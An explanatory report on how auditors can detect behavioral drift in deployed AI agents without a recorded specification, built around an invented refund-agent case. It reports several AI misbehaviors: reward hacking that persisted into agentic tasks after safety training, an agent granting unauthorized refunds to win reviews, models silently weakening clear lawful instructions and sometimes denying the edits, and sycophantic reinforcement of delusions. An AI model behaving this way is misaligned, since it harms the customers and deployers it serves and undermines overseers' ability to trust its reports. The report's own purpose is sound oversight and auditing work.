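# Detecting behavioral drift in AI systems when no intended behavior was recorded

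## What can and cannot be asked without a recorded baseline

Behavioral drift is a change in an AI system's behavior away from what the people responsible for it intended. People usually check for drift by comparing the system's present behavior with a baseline. The baseline can be a specification, which is a statement of intended behavior written before or during deployment, or a sample of the system's earlier behavior.

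An auditor can often establish from logs alone that a system's behavior has changed, even without a specification. Calling the change drift also requires a claim about what somebody intended. If no record of that intention survives, the auditor has to infer it from the remaining evidence, and the reconstructed specification may be wrong.

Missing baselines are a familiar problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists setting performance baselines as a gap in current practice and detecting drift as a barrier. *The Intent Debt* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same problem in software teams. When goals and reasons stay in people's heads, the system drifts and "nobody can say when it diverged or why."

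### An example: the refund agent

Suppose a retailer put an AI agent in charge of refund requests on its website in January. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due and, if so, pays it. The retailer never wrote down a refund policy. Any guidance the agent had was in its standing instructions, which an employee replaced at some point during the year without keeping a copy of the old version.

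By autumn the finance team thinks the agent is too generous. It seems to pay claims it would have turned down in the spring, though nobody can point to a rule it is breaking.

### What can change in a deployed system

The retailer's agent has four main parts. The model is a language model that an outside developer trained. The retailer pays to use it and is the deployer, meaning the company that put the model to work. The system prompt contains the instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. Tools are functions the model can call, here one to look up an order and one to issue a payment. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies the prompt, the tools, any memory of past conversations, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers.

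Each of these can change without anyone at the retailer noticing. Changes to the model are the hardest to see. Providers update models under unchanged names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they retested the same model name two months later, the balance between harmful and helpful responses had reversed.

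The harness can make a large difference to how a model behaves. Kirgis and colleagues also compared ChatGPT-4o on the chat website with what they believed, based on OpenAI's documentation, was the same model accessed through the programming interface. The website version referred users to outside help 40 times as often as the programming interface version.

A single setting can also have a large effect. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced this change deliberately, in a small model, but a deployer that turns reasoning down to save money may likewise reveal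 a change that happened months before.

System prompts are easy to edit, and the refund agent shows how easily the old text is lost. Tools can change an agent's behavior too, but they are easy to forget. If the retailer's order system begins to report the delivery date instead of the purchase date, any time limit on refunds becomes longer, even though the model and the prompt haven't changed. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists tool integration, safety patches and changes to the documents a model retrieves among the things that can shift a model's behavior while its public name stays the same.

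The system may also be unchanged while the input mix, the proportions in which different kinds of request arrive, has changed. If more customers write in about broken goods, the agent pays more refunds even though it treats each kind of request as it did before. Behavioral change means a difference in how the system responds to the same kind of input at two times, so a rise in total refunds does not establish it.

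### Three questions and what each needs

The finance team's suspicion raises three separate questions. Has the agent's behavior changed? Has it departed from what was intended? Does it break a norm that applies regardless of what anyone intended?

**Has behavior changed?** Answering this requires samples of behavior from two times, on comparable requests, but not knowing which behavior was right. Kaplan makes the related point that when one AI model grades another's answers, any grader biases that are the same before and after cancel in the comparison, unless the change falls wholly within the grader's blind spots.

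The auditor needs to know how much the system's output varies when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on two small models. Users expect repeatable output when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, but the number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer.

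Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", a broader use of "drift" than this report's, since the models had not changed. Much of the variation may be harmless, because the study's measures count a paraphrase as a difference. An auditor who compared the wording of the refund agent's replies in January and October would almost certainly find differences, so it is better to compare its decisions to pay or refuse. Kaplan's safeguard is a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and treats any difference between them as noise.

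**Has it left its intended behavior?** This needs a specification, original or reconstructed. A formal definition makes the dependence plain. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift within a single task, over the agent's trajectory, the logged sequence of its messages, tool calls and results. Write G(T) for the set of reference sequences that carry out task T faithfully. Drift begins at step d if:

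- some reference in G(T) matches every step the agent took before d; and
- from d onward, every reference in G(T) fails to match the agent's steps at least once.

The agent may return to the task for a while after d, for instance by making a call that also happens to suit the real task, so a run of good steps does not rule out drift. The definition is exact, but applying it requires G(T). For the refund agent, G(T) would contain the acceptable ways of handling a given request, which the retailer never wrote down.

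Osmani doubts that anyone can supply the missing intent afterwards. A model that reads old code can offer a plausible reason for a 300-millisecond delay, but it cannot determine whether the delay was a design decision, a test result or a number that someone typed once and forgot. As Osmani puts it, "A guess about intent isn't the intent." That seems right when the only evidence is code or behavior, since different rules can explain the same outputs equally well (the problem of non-identifiability). It is too pessimistic when other evidence survives, such as an old draft of the prompt or an email about what the agent was for. Even then, the reconstruction is a hypothesis that the auditor has to test.

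**Does the behavior break a norm that holds regardless of any baseline?** An auditor can answer this from the norm and the present behavior, without any history. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent in July 2026. A company email had mistakenly announced a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. When a customer asked about the increase, the agent confirmed the false price. To fault that answer, an auditor needs only the true price and the rule that a shop should not mislead its customers.

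A norm can also change while the system's behavior stays the same. From January 1, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or to call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A chatbot that already keeps such customers waiting for an hour could start to breach the rule on that date.

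Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended, from compliance monitoring, which checks whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines. Practitioners struggled mostly with how to measure functionality, and less with what to measure. An auditor with no specification has a harder problem, because the intended behavior is also unknown.

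Outside norms probably will not determine whether the refund agent's generous refunds are a fault, because a retailer is generally free to give its own money away. The refunds are a fault only if the retailer did not want them.

### Change without drift, misalignment without change

Switching from one model to the next can change behavior in a way the developer wants. Kirgis and colleagues found that, on the chat website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behavior per turn, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as ChatGPT-5. AI companies had suggested that they were trying to curb such behavior, so the difference is not evidence of drift. Comparing logs from before and after the switch would still correctly flag a large change, but it would not show that anything had gone wrong.

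Misalignment is harder to catch when it is present from the first day and doesn't change. A system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that the people responsible for it would reject. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that learned to get rewards by cheating during training on coding tasks, and also became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training made it look aligned in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent. If a company deployed such a model as an agent, its logs might look the same in October as in January, so a search for change would not reveal the misalignment.

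Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, relaying a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, mentions a case similar to the retailer's, in which a customer service agent granted unauthorized refunds to win positive reviews. If the agent did this from the start, it was misaligned but did not drift. If it followed the refund rules at first and later began to pursue reviews, it showed goal drift, which is an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal towards another. In published experiments on goal drift, researchers have an advantage over the retailer because they set the goal themselves and know what it was.

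### Whose intent counts

So far, "intended" has meant what whoever is responsible for the system wants, but a deployed system has to serve several parties. The developer has intentions for the model, the deployer for the product, and the user for the conversation.

Some developers publish a description of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced a new version of the company's description, the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, the companies that build on the model (deployers, in the terms used above) direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ordering a chain of command, which OpenAI wants models to follow even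 when some people would dislike the result in a particular case.

One act can satisfy one of these parties and fail another. Suppose the refund agent refunds a pair of boots that a customer has worn for two months. The customer is pleased, and the model's developer has no obvious objection because the refund crosses none of its boundaries, but the retailer's finance team objects. The retailer itself may be divided, if the manager who commissioned the agent wanted easy refunds to keep customers loyal.

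Air Canada's chatbot led a grieving passenger to believe that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a full-price ticket. The airline's website carried the correct policy, which did not allow refunds after travel, Moneywise reports. The chatbot's answer therefore matched what the passenger hoped for but contradicted what the airline intended. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed and ordered a partial refund with interest and fees, according to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, defends this kind of result under the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes a business responsible for what its representatives appear entitled to say. A deployer can therefore be bound by what a user expected even if it intended something else.

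An auditor should therefore say whose intent a finding concerns. For the refund agent, it is mainly the retailer's, because how generous to be with refunds is a commercial choice that the developer leaves to the retailer. Shoppers' expectations are useful mostly as evidence of what the retailer promised.

Other cases depend on what the user wanted, which can be just as poorly recorded. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Auditors risk doing the same if they fill gaps in the record with what a sensible person would have wanted.

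Intentions also change over time. Mowshowitz found the chain of command essentially unchanged in the new Spec, but one principle, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, had moved to a level where users can override it. Deployers change their intentions too, usually with less documentation. If the employee who replaced the refund agent's prompt was told to make refunds easier, the autumn's generous refunds are what the retailer by then intended. The agent has drifted if the employee only meant to make it sound friendlier and deleted a limit on refunds by accident, but the refund logs could look the same in both cases.

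## Collecting and ranking the records that survive

Records other than the refund logs may show why the employee replaced the agent's prompt, but companies routinely lose many of them, so the auditor should secure the remaining records before anyone tries to fix the agent.

### Freezing the logs, configuration and model version

The auditor first copies the logs to storage that is exempt from automatic deletion. If the retailer's logging software deletes entries after 300 days, for example, the agent's first conversations, from mid-January, would be deleted in November. The copy should include whole conversations and tool calls, since a conversation may contain traces of a lost prompt. Data protection law may limit how long the auditor can keep customers' details, so the auditor may need to replace names and addresses with codes.

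The auditor next collects the configuration, which includes the current system prompt, the tools and their permissions, the contents of any memory, and settings such as temperature and reasoning level. The auditor also needs the exact model version, not just the model's public name. Some deployers cannot find this out on their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes HubSpot Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents by filling in templates. Breeze selects the model automatically, and the business cannot inspect the model's underlying behavior. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way businesses will use the platform. An auditor of a Breeze agent would therefore have to ask both HubSpot and the business for records.

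It is also worth sending the agent a fixed set of requests right away and saving the answers, because the provider may retire the model, and nobody could collect that sample afterward.

Routine maintenance destroys evidence too. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their standing instructions and task prompts to avoid bloated context. That may be good engineering, but a line that looks unnecessary could be the last written record of a refund limit. Deployers should save the old text before they trim it.

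### What to look for

Records of intent often survive outside the system. For old software, Baker's *How to Capture Intent when Coding with Agents* suggests searching code-review discussions, change histories, Slack conversations, shared documents, user-facing pages and incident histories, and asking any senior engineers who are still around. Conversations with coding assistants are also worth searching, because an engineer who used an assistant to build the refund agent would have typed out what the agent was for. However, Baker notes that some assistants store these conversations in a temporary folder.

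For each record, the auditor notes who made it, when, and whether it is independent of the behavior in dispute. A record is independent if its contents would be the same no matter how the agent later behaved. The table below lists records roughly from the strongest evidence of intent to the weakest, and every detail in the last column is invented.

| Record | Who made it, and when | What it shows | Independent of the disputed behavior? | Refund agent (invented) |
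|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt versions | Deployer's staff, before each version went live | What the deployer told the system to do | Yes, for versions older than the dispute | Only the current text survives |
| Tickets, emails, chat messages | Managers and engineers, mostly around launch | Why the deployer wanted the system, and any limits they discussed | Yes, if they predate the dispute | A January ticket asks for "fast refunds on small orders" |
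| Tool permissions | Engineers, at setup | The most the system could do | Usually | The payment tool caps each refund at $200 |
| Tests | Engineers, before launch or after a fault | Answers that somebody thought right, or merely observed | Only if nobody copied the expected answers from the system's output | One of eight launch tests expects a refusal 60 days after purchase |
| Sales and help pages | Marketing or support staff, at various dates | What the deployer promised customers | Yes, if they predate the dispute | The help page gives a 30-day limit, but its last edit came a week after finance complained |
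| Training examples and feedback ratings | Staff, contractors or customers, before launch or during use | Which answers people preferred | Partly, as raters often see the system's own answers | Support staff rated 400 replies between March and May |
| Staff memories | People involved at launch, speaking during the audit | Reasons that nobody wrote down | No, unless an older record supports them | The manager who commissioned the agent remembers wanting "easy" refunds |
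| Logs | The system, continuously | What the system did | No, they record the disputed behavior itself | Complete since January |

These records suggest that the retailer wanted a time limit of less than 60 days, but they don't establish the exact limit. The ticket never defines a small order. The $200 cap shows how much the agent could pay without help, but not which claims below $200 deserved payment. The launch test is the best evidence of a time limit, but Osmani warns that tests may record a system's previous behavior rather than what was intended. If an engineer ran the agent, saw it refuse a claim on a 60-day-old order and saved that answer as the expected one, the test shows only how the agent behaved in January. The auditor should find out who wrote the expected answer and what they based it on.

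When records agree, whether they have separate origins matters more than how many there are. If the manager's recollection and the edited help page both come from the same October meeting, they count as one piece of evidence.

A genuine written instruction shows what someone wanted but not what the system did. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 language models 145 lawful, clear work orders, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or an HR policy, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the request without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 averaged 5.8%.

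AlShikh's result also affects how to read the company's own documents. If a model drafted the retailer's help page, the published wording may differ from what the employee asked for, so the request is better evidence of intent than the page. Asking the model afterwards only partly solves this. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, about three-quarters of the replies included an admission that the model had substituted its own judgment, while a fifth deflected, denied the edit or kept the caveats.

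### Common errors

Once finance objects, someone will probably write a refund policy. It may be written in good faith and useful from then on, but it records what the retailer wants in October. The auditor should check every document's editing history as well as its printed date. A copy of the help page archived in the spring, showing the same 30-day limit, would be much stronger evidence than the current page.

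People who have watched an agent for months may come to remember its current behavior as what was originally intended. Interviewing them separately, before they see the logs, reduces this risk. It also helps to ask about specific events, such as a claim they discussed in February, rather than what the policy was.

**Logs of failures only.** Some companies keep a conversation only if the customer complained or the software reported an error. Suppose the agent refused 300 of 1,000 refund requests in March and 100 of 1,000 in September. Half the customers it refused complained, and nobody who received a refund did. The logs would hold 150 conversations from March and 50 from September, all refusals. The refusal rate in the logs would be 100% in both months, although the true rate had fallen from 30% to 10%. Payment records, which cover every refund, would reveal the drop.

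### How law infers intent from incomplete records

Courts and regulators often have to decide what a company intended when its records are partial or self-serving.

The EU AI Act ties many of its duties to a system's "intended purpose". Article 3(12), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The evidence of its intention is what it stated in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the related definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unclear about whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention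 matters. Article 3(12) names the provider, but that is little help when it is unclear what the deployer wanted. General-purpose models raise another problem because their makers do not build them for any specific use, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out.

Under US medical device law, evidence of intended use is not limited to documents. 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), defines "intended uses" as the objective intent of those legally responsible for a product's labeling. Their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all show that intent. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, lists further kinds of evidence, including directions to sales staff, internal documents and claims that the company never made public. A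 manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use an authorized device for an unapproved purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended one. Under the rule, intended uses can change after a product enters the market, and a distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labeling to match.

US commercial contract law ranks the evidence of what an agreement means. Under Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), courts should read an agreement's express terms and the surrounding conduct as consistent wherever that is reasonable. Where it is not, express terms come first, followed by course of performance (how the parties have repeatedly carried out this agreement), course of dealing (how they behaved in earlier transactions) and usage of trade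 (the regular practice of the business). Conduct counts as course of performance only if the other party knew about it, had a chance to object and accepted it. Such conduct can also show that the parties waived or modified a written term.

### What an auditor can borrow

The contract ranking carries over fairly well. For the refund agent, a dated prompt would serve as the express terms. Refunds that an informed manager reviewed and let stand would come next, followed by the decisions of the human staff who handled refunds before January, and then by the habits of other retailers. The rule of first trying to read the records as consistent is also useful. The ticket's "fast refunds" and the test's refusal at 60 days do not conflict if the retailer wanted to pay quickly on requests made within a time limit.

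Under the device rule, design also counts as evidence, so tool permissions rank high in the inventory. An engineer who gave the agent a payment tool presumably meant it to pay some claims without asking.

Under the US contract rule, accepting repeated conduct without objection can help to show what an agreement means. Under the US device rule, a manufacturer's knowledge of an unapproved use is not enough by itself to show that it intended that use. The contract rule seems the better guide here, because a retailer can change its agent, while a manufacturer does not control doctors. But the contract rule applies only if the party that accepted the conduct knew about it. If finance received only a monthly total, it did not know which claims the agent was paying, so its silence in June is not evidence of what it wanted.

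The analogy fails in other respects. Each party to a contract can object, but the agent is not a party to anything. An auditor who treated its repeated refunds as a course of performance, without evidence that an informed person accepted them, would count any unnoticed drift as intended. The legal tests also allocate responsibility, so they can hold a company to what its conduct implied even if nobody there had it in mind, whereas an audit tries to find out what people actually meant.

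The AI Act and the device rule are also less specific than an auditor needs, because they address what a product is for. "Deciding refund requests" would be an adequate description of the agent's intended use, but it would not settle whether the agent should refund a pair of boots after 45 days. And unlike a court, which has to reach a decision, an auditor can report that the evidence supports two readings.

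### What companies must keep, and from when

The AI Act will require some of these records, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside that class.

Providers of high-risk systems must draw up technical documentation. According to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, they must also keep that documentation for ten years, and the system must be able to log events throughout its lifetime. Article 19, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a minimum of only six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

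None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it took effect on July 27, 2026. They will start on December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the European Commission, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending regulation also lets smaller companies supply their technical documentation on a simplified form.

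Even then, the six-month minimum will often be too short for a drift investigation. A company could launch a system in January, lawfully delete the first logs in July and begin to suspect a change in October. It would still have the technical documentation, but no record of how the system first behaved.

### How often documentation is missing

No survey covers deployers' private files, so nobody knows how many deployers are in the retailer's position. The closest evidence is a study of public documentation for commercial agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Agents for business workflows, the category closest to the refund agent, lacked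 66% of those entries, compared with 44% for chat products.

An auditor would particularly want some of the missing items. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had their own system card (a developer's report on a system's testing and risks) rather than one for the underlying model. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, says a report on the model is not enough because critical behaviors also come from the agent's "planning, tools, memory, and policies".

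These figures measure what companies publish, and developers may hold records they do not share. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use or for a single specialized task. Such agents could easily have less complete records than leading commercial products, though the index has no data to confirm this.

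### Using the developer's published behavior document

The model's developer may have documented intended behavior even if the deployer did not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the Model Spec's rules into hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, and defaults, which describe how the model should behave when nobody has specified otherwise. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remained adjustable defaults after the October 29 revision.

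If the refund agent runs on an OpenAI model, the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec applied to it whatever the lost prompt contained, so the auditor can use them without recovering the prompt. Defaults are less certain, because the retailer may have changed them. Under the Spec, context can shift some defaults, such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override others, such as truthfulness. So if the agent misled customers about their orders, the auditor can presume that the developer did not intend it, unless there is evidence that the old prompt called for it. The Spec does not include the retailer's refund limit because, as OpenAI notes, it describes the model and not the entire product.

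The auditor has to use the version that was in force at the time. The October revision retired much of the detailed style guidance, so an auditor reviewing a complaint about the agent's tone in June needs the earlier text. Newsroom America reports that the revision also added a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. An auditor who applied that subsection to a refund decision from March would judge the agent by guidance that OpenAI had not yet published.

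A model that departs from the Spec may never have complied with it, so the departure does not prove drift. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or teach something inconsistent with it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the Spec's text-based policies. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the answers and may have favored its own. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests and did not cover agents at work, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would comply.

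Other developers' documents may be harder to use in this way. Constantin reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. An auditor can check a logged refund against a rule more easily than against a description of good character.

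## Finding when behavior changed

After securing the records, the auditor finds out whether the agent's behavior changed and, if so, when. Knowing the date narrows the search for a cause to events around that time.

### Choosing what to measure

The auditor first decides which features of the agent's behavior to measure. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) treats this as mainly an engineering decision that should involve people who know the process, not just statisticians. The retailer's finance team is worried about money, so the obvious measures are the share of requests the agent approves and the average amount it pays.

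A single overall score can miss a change that affects only part of the agent's behavior. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested a model on seven dimensions of alignment after fine-tuning it on harmful advice. Two dimensions shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move.

Using many measures creates the opposite problem. An auditor who tests ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *You've Changed*, where they compared texts from different language models on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They tested each feature with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and so can detect a change in spread even if the average stays the same. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold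 by the number of tests. With ten measures, the threshold for each would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

Simple text features were enough to tell the models apart, but Dima and colleagues gave every model the same prompts. The refund agent's wording depends partly on what customers write to it, which is another reason to compare its decisions rather than its wording.

The auditor also has to choose how to group the data. Daily figures for a small shop are very noisy, and monthly figures blur the date of a change. Weekly figures for each type of request are a reasonable compromise. The auditor should choose the measures and the grouping before looking at the results, since anyone who tries enough combinations will eventually find a difference by chance.

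### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A well-known dispute shows how a poorly chosen test can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task in the paper's original version was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many people already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse and took the result as confirmation.

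Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. When they asked the same models about 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on primes and 100% on composites, regardless of how good its arithmetic is. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's answering habits had changed, and that the original paper gave no evidence of lost ability.

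They made a similar point about programming. The June version added text around its code, and the original test failed any answer that would not run exactly as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure supports the reply, because a model that calls nearly every number composite will get about half of a balanced list right. The March figure fits it less well, because a model that always answered "prime" would also have scored about 50%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, many of which are even or end in 5.

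The June version also stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four. That instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but it made almost no difference in June. This was a real change in behavior and could have broken a product that relied on the written steps, but it did not establish that the model could no longer do the task.

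An auditor of the refund agent could make the same mistake by testing it only on claims that deserve a refund. An agent that had begun to approve everything would then appear to have improved.

Chen and colleagues also counted mismatches, meaning prompts for which the two versions gave different final answers. This measure doesn't require a right answer. On a second mathematical task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. Kaplan notes that they also compared a version with itself, as a kind of null test, and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

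### Separating changed requests from changed behavior

Suppose the auditor takes 4,000 consecutive refund requests, from mid-April to early October, and compares the first 2,000 with the second 2,000. The approval rate rose 11.5 percentage points, from 62% to 73.5%. The table splits the requests by the customer's reason for wanting a refund. All its figures are invented.

| Reason | First 2,000 requests | Approved | Second 2,000 requests | Approved |
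|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 600 (30%) | 540 (90%) | 900 (45%) | 810 (90%) |
| Change of mind | 1,400 (70%) | 700 (50%) | 1,100 (55%) | 660 (60%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,240 (62%) | 2,000 | 1,470 (73.5%) |

The agent approved 90% of damaged-goods claims in both periods, but such claims became more common. To see how much this matters, the auditor applies the old approval rates to the new input mix:

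0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 50% = 68%

The change in input mix would therefore have raised the approval rate 6 points, from 62% to 68%, even if the agent had treated each type of request as before. The remaining 5.5 points come from a change in behavior, because the agent's approval rate for change-of-mind claims rose by 10 points and these claims made up 55% of the new requests (0.55 × 10 = 5.5).

The split depends on which mix the auditor holds fixed. If it is the old mix, the change in behavior accounts for 7 points (0.70 × 10) and the change in mix for 4.5. Both splits are correct but measure slightly different things, so the auditor should state which one the report uses. The 10-point rise in change-of-mind approvals is the same either way and is the better figure to investigate.

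Chance could produce some difference between two samples, so the auditor next compares the rise with the variation to expect if nothing had changed. Across both periods the agent approved 1,360 of 2,500 change-of-mind claims, or 54.4%. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.544 × 0.456 × (1/1,400 + 1/1,100)) ≈ 0.020

Dividing the 10-point rise by this 2-point standard error gives a z-score of about 5. If the decisions were independent and the approval rate had not changed, a gap this large would appear less than once in a million comparisons.

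The auditor should also work out how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors for a conventional test at the 5% level. For change-of-mind claims, that is about 5.6 points, so a rise of two or three points would probably have gone undetected. Halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as much data.

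A similar calculation applies where the auditor found no change. The approval rate for damaged goods was 90% in both periods, but a small change could go undetected in finite samples. In such cases Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Here it is about 2.6 points either way, so the auditor can say that any change in how the agent treated damaged goods was probably smaller than that. This is more informative than reporting no change.

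The approval rate can rise because the mix of claims changed, even if the agent's behavior didn't. For example, if customers began to write in sooner after buying, more of their change-of-mind claims would fall within any time limit, and approvals would rise. Hospitals have a similar problem when they track death rates, because patients are sicker in some months than in others. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the usual solution in healthcare, which is to fit a risk adjustment model first and then monitor the outcomes. The auditor could use the early requests to fit a model that predicts approval from the order's age, its price and the customer's reason, and then check whether the agent approved more of the later requests than the model predicted.

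If the agent itself records each customer's reason, a change in how it labels requests could look like a change in the mix of requests. To check for this, a person or a separate model should relabel a sample of requests from both periods without knowing which period each came from.

Finally, a statistically clear change may still be too small to matter. In the example, the agent approved about 110 more change-of-mind claims in the second period than it would have at the old rate. Finance can judge whether that is worth pursuing.

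### Dating the change

Manufacturers have long had to work out from past measurements whether a production process was stable. Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014), in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*, call this work Phase I. Its purpose is to find a stable stretch of data to use as a baseline. In Phase II, the manufacturer compares new measurements with that baseline as they arrive.

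The standard tool is the control chart, which plots a measure over time between two limits. The version for proportions is the p-chart. If the agent approved Dᵢ of nᵢ requests in week i, the plotted point and the center line are, as in NCSS's *P Charts*:

- pᵢ = Dᵢ / nᵢ
- p̄ = (sum of all Dᵢ) / (sum of all nᵢ)

The limits usually lie three standard errors from the center line:

- p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄) / nᵢ)

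Suppose the 4,000 requests cover 25 weeks, with 100 change-of-mind claims each week. For simplicity, assume the agent approved exactly 50% of these claims in each of the first 14 weeks and 60% in each of the last 11. The center line is 54.4%, and the limits are about 39.5% and 69.3%. Every week falls inside the limits, so the chart doesn't reveal the change, even though it was easy to detect with the earlier comparison.

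This happens because a p-chart judges each week separately, which suits large jumps and single odd weeks. For smaller shifts that last, Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend change-point methods, which estimate when the level of a series moved. The simplest is to try every possible split. For each week k, the auditor compares all the claims up to and including week k with all the later ones:

zₖ = (p_after − p_before) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n_before + 1/n_after))

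The behavior most likely changed at the split with the largest zₖ, ignoring its sign. In the invented series, zₖ is 2.8 for a split after week 7, 5.0 after week 14 and 2.8 after week 20. The change therefore most likely came between weeks 14 and 15, in the second half of July.

Because the auditor searched 24 possible splits, the usual threshold of about 2 is too low. The Bonferroni correction raises it to about 3.1, and the peak is still well above that. The date of the change is less certain than the fact that one occurred. Splits after weeks 13 and 15 both give 4.6, and in real data random variation could easily move the peak by a week or more. The auditor should report a window of several weeks and check the records for prompt edits, model updates and tool changes during that window.

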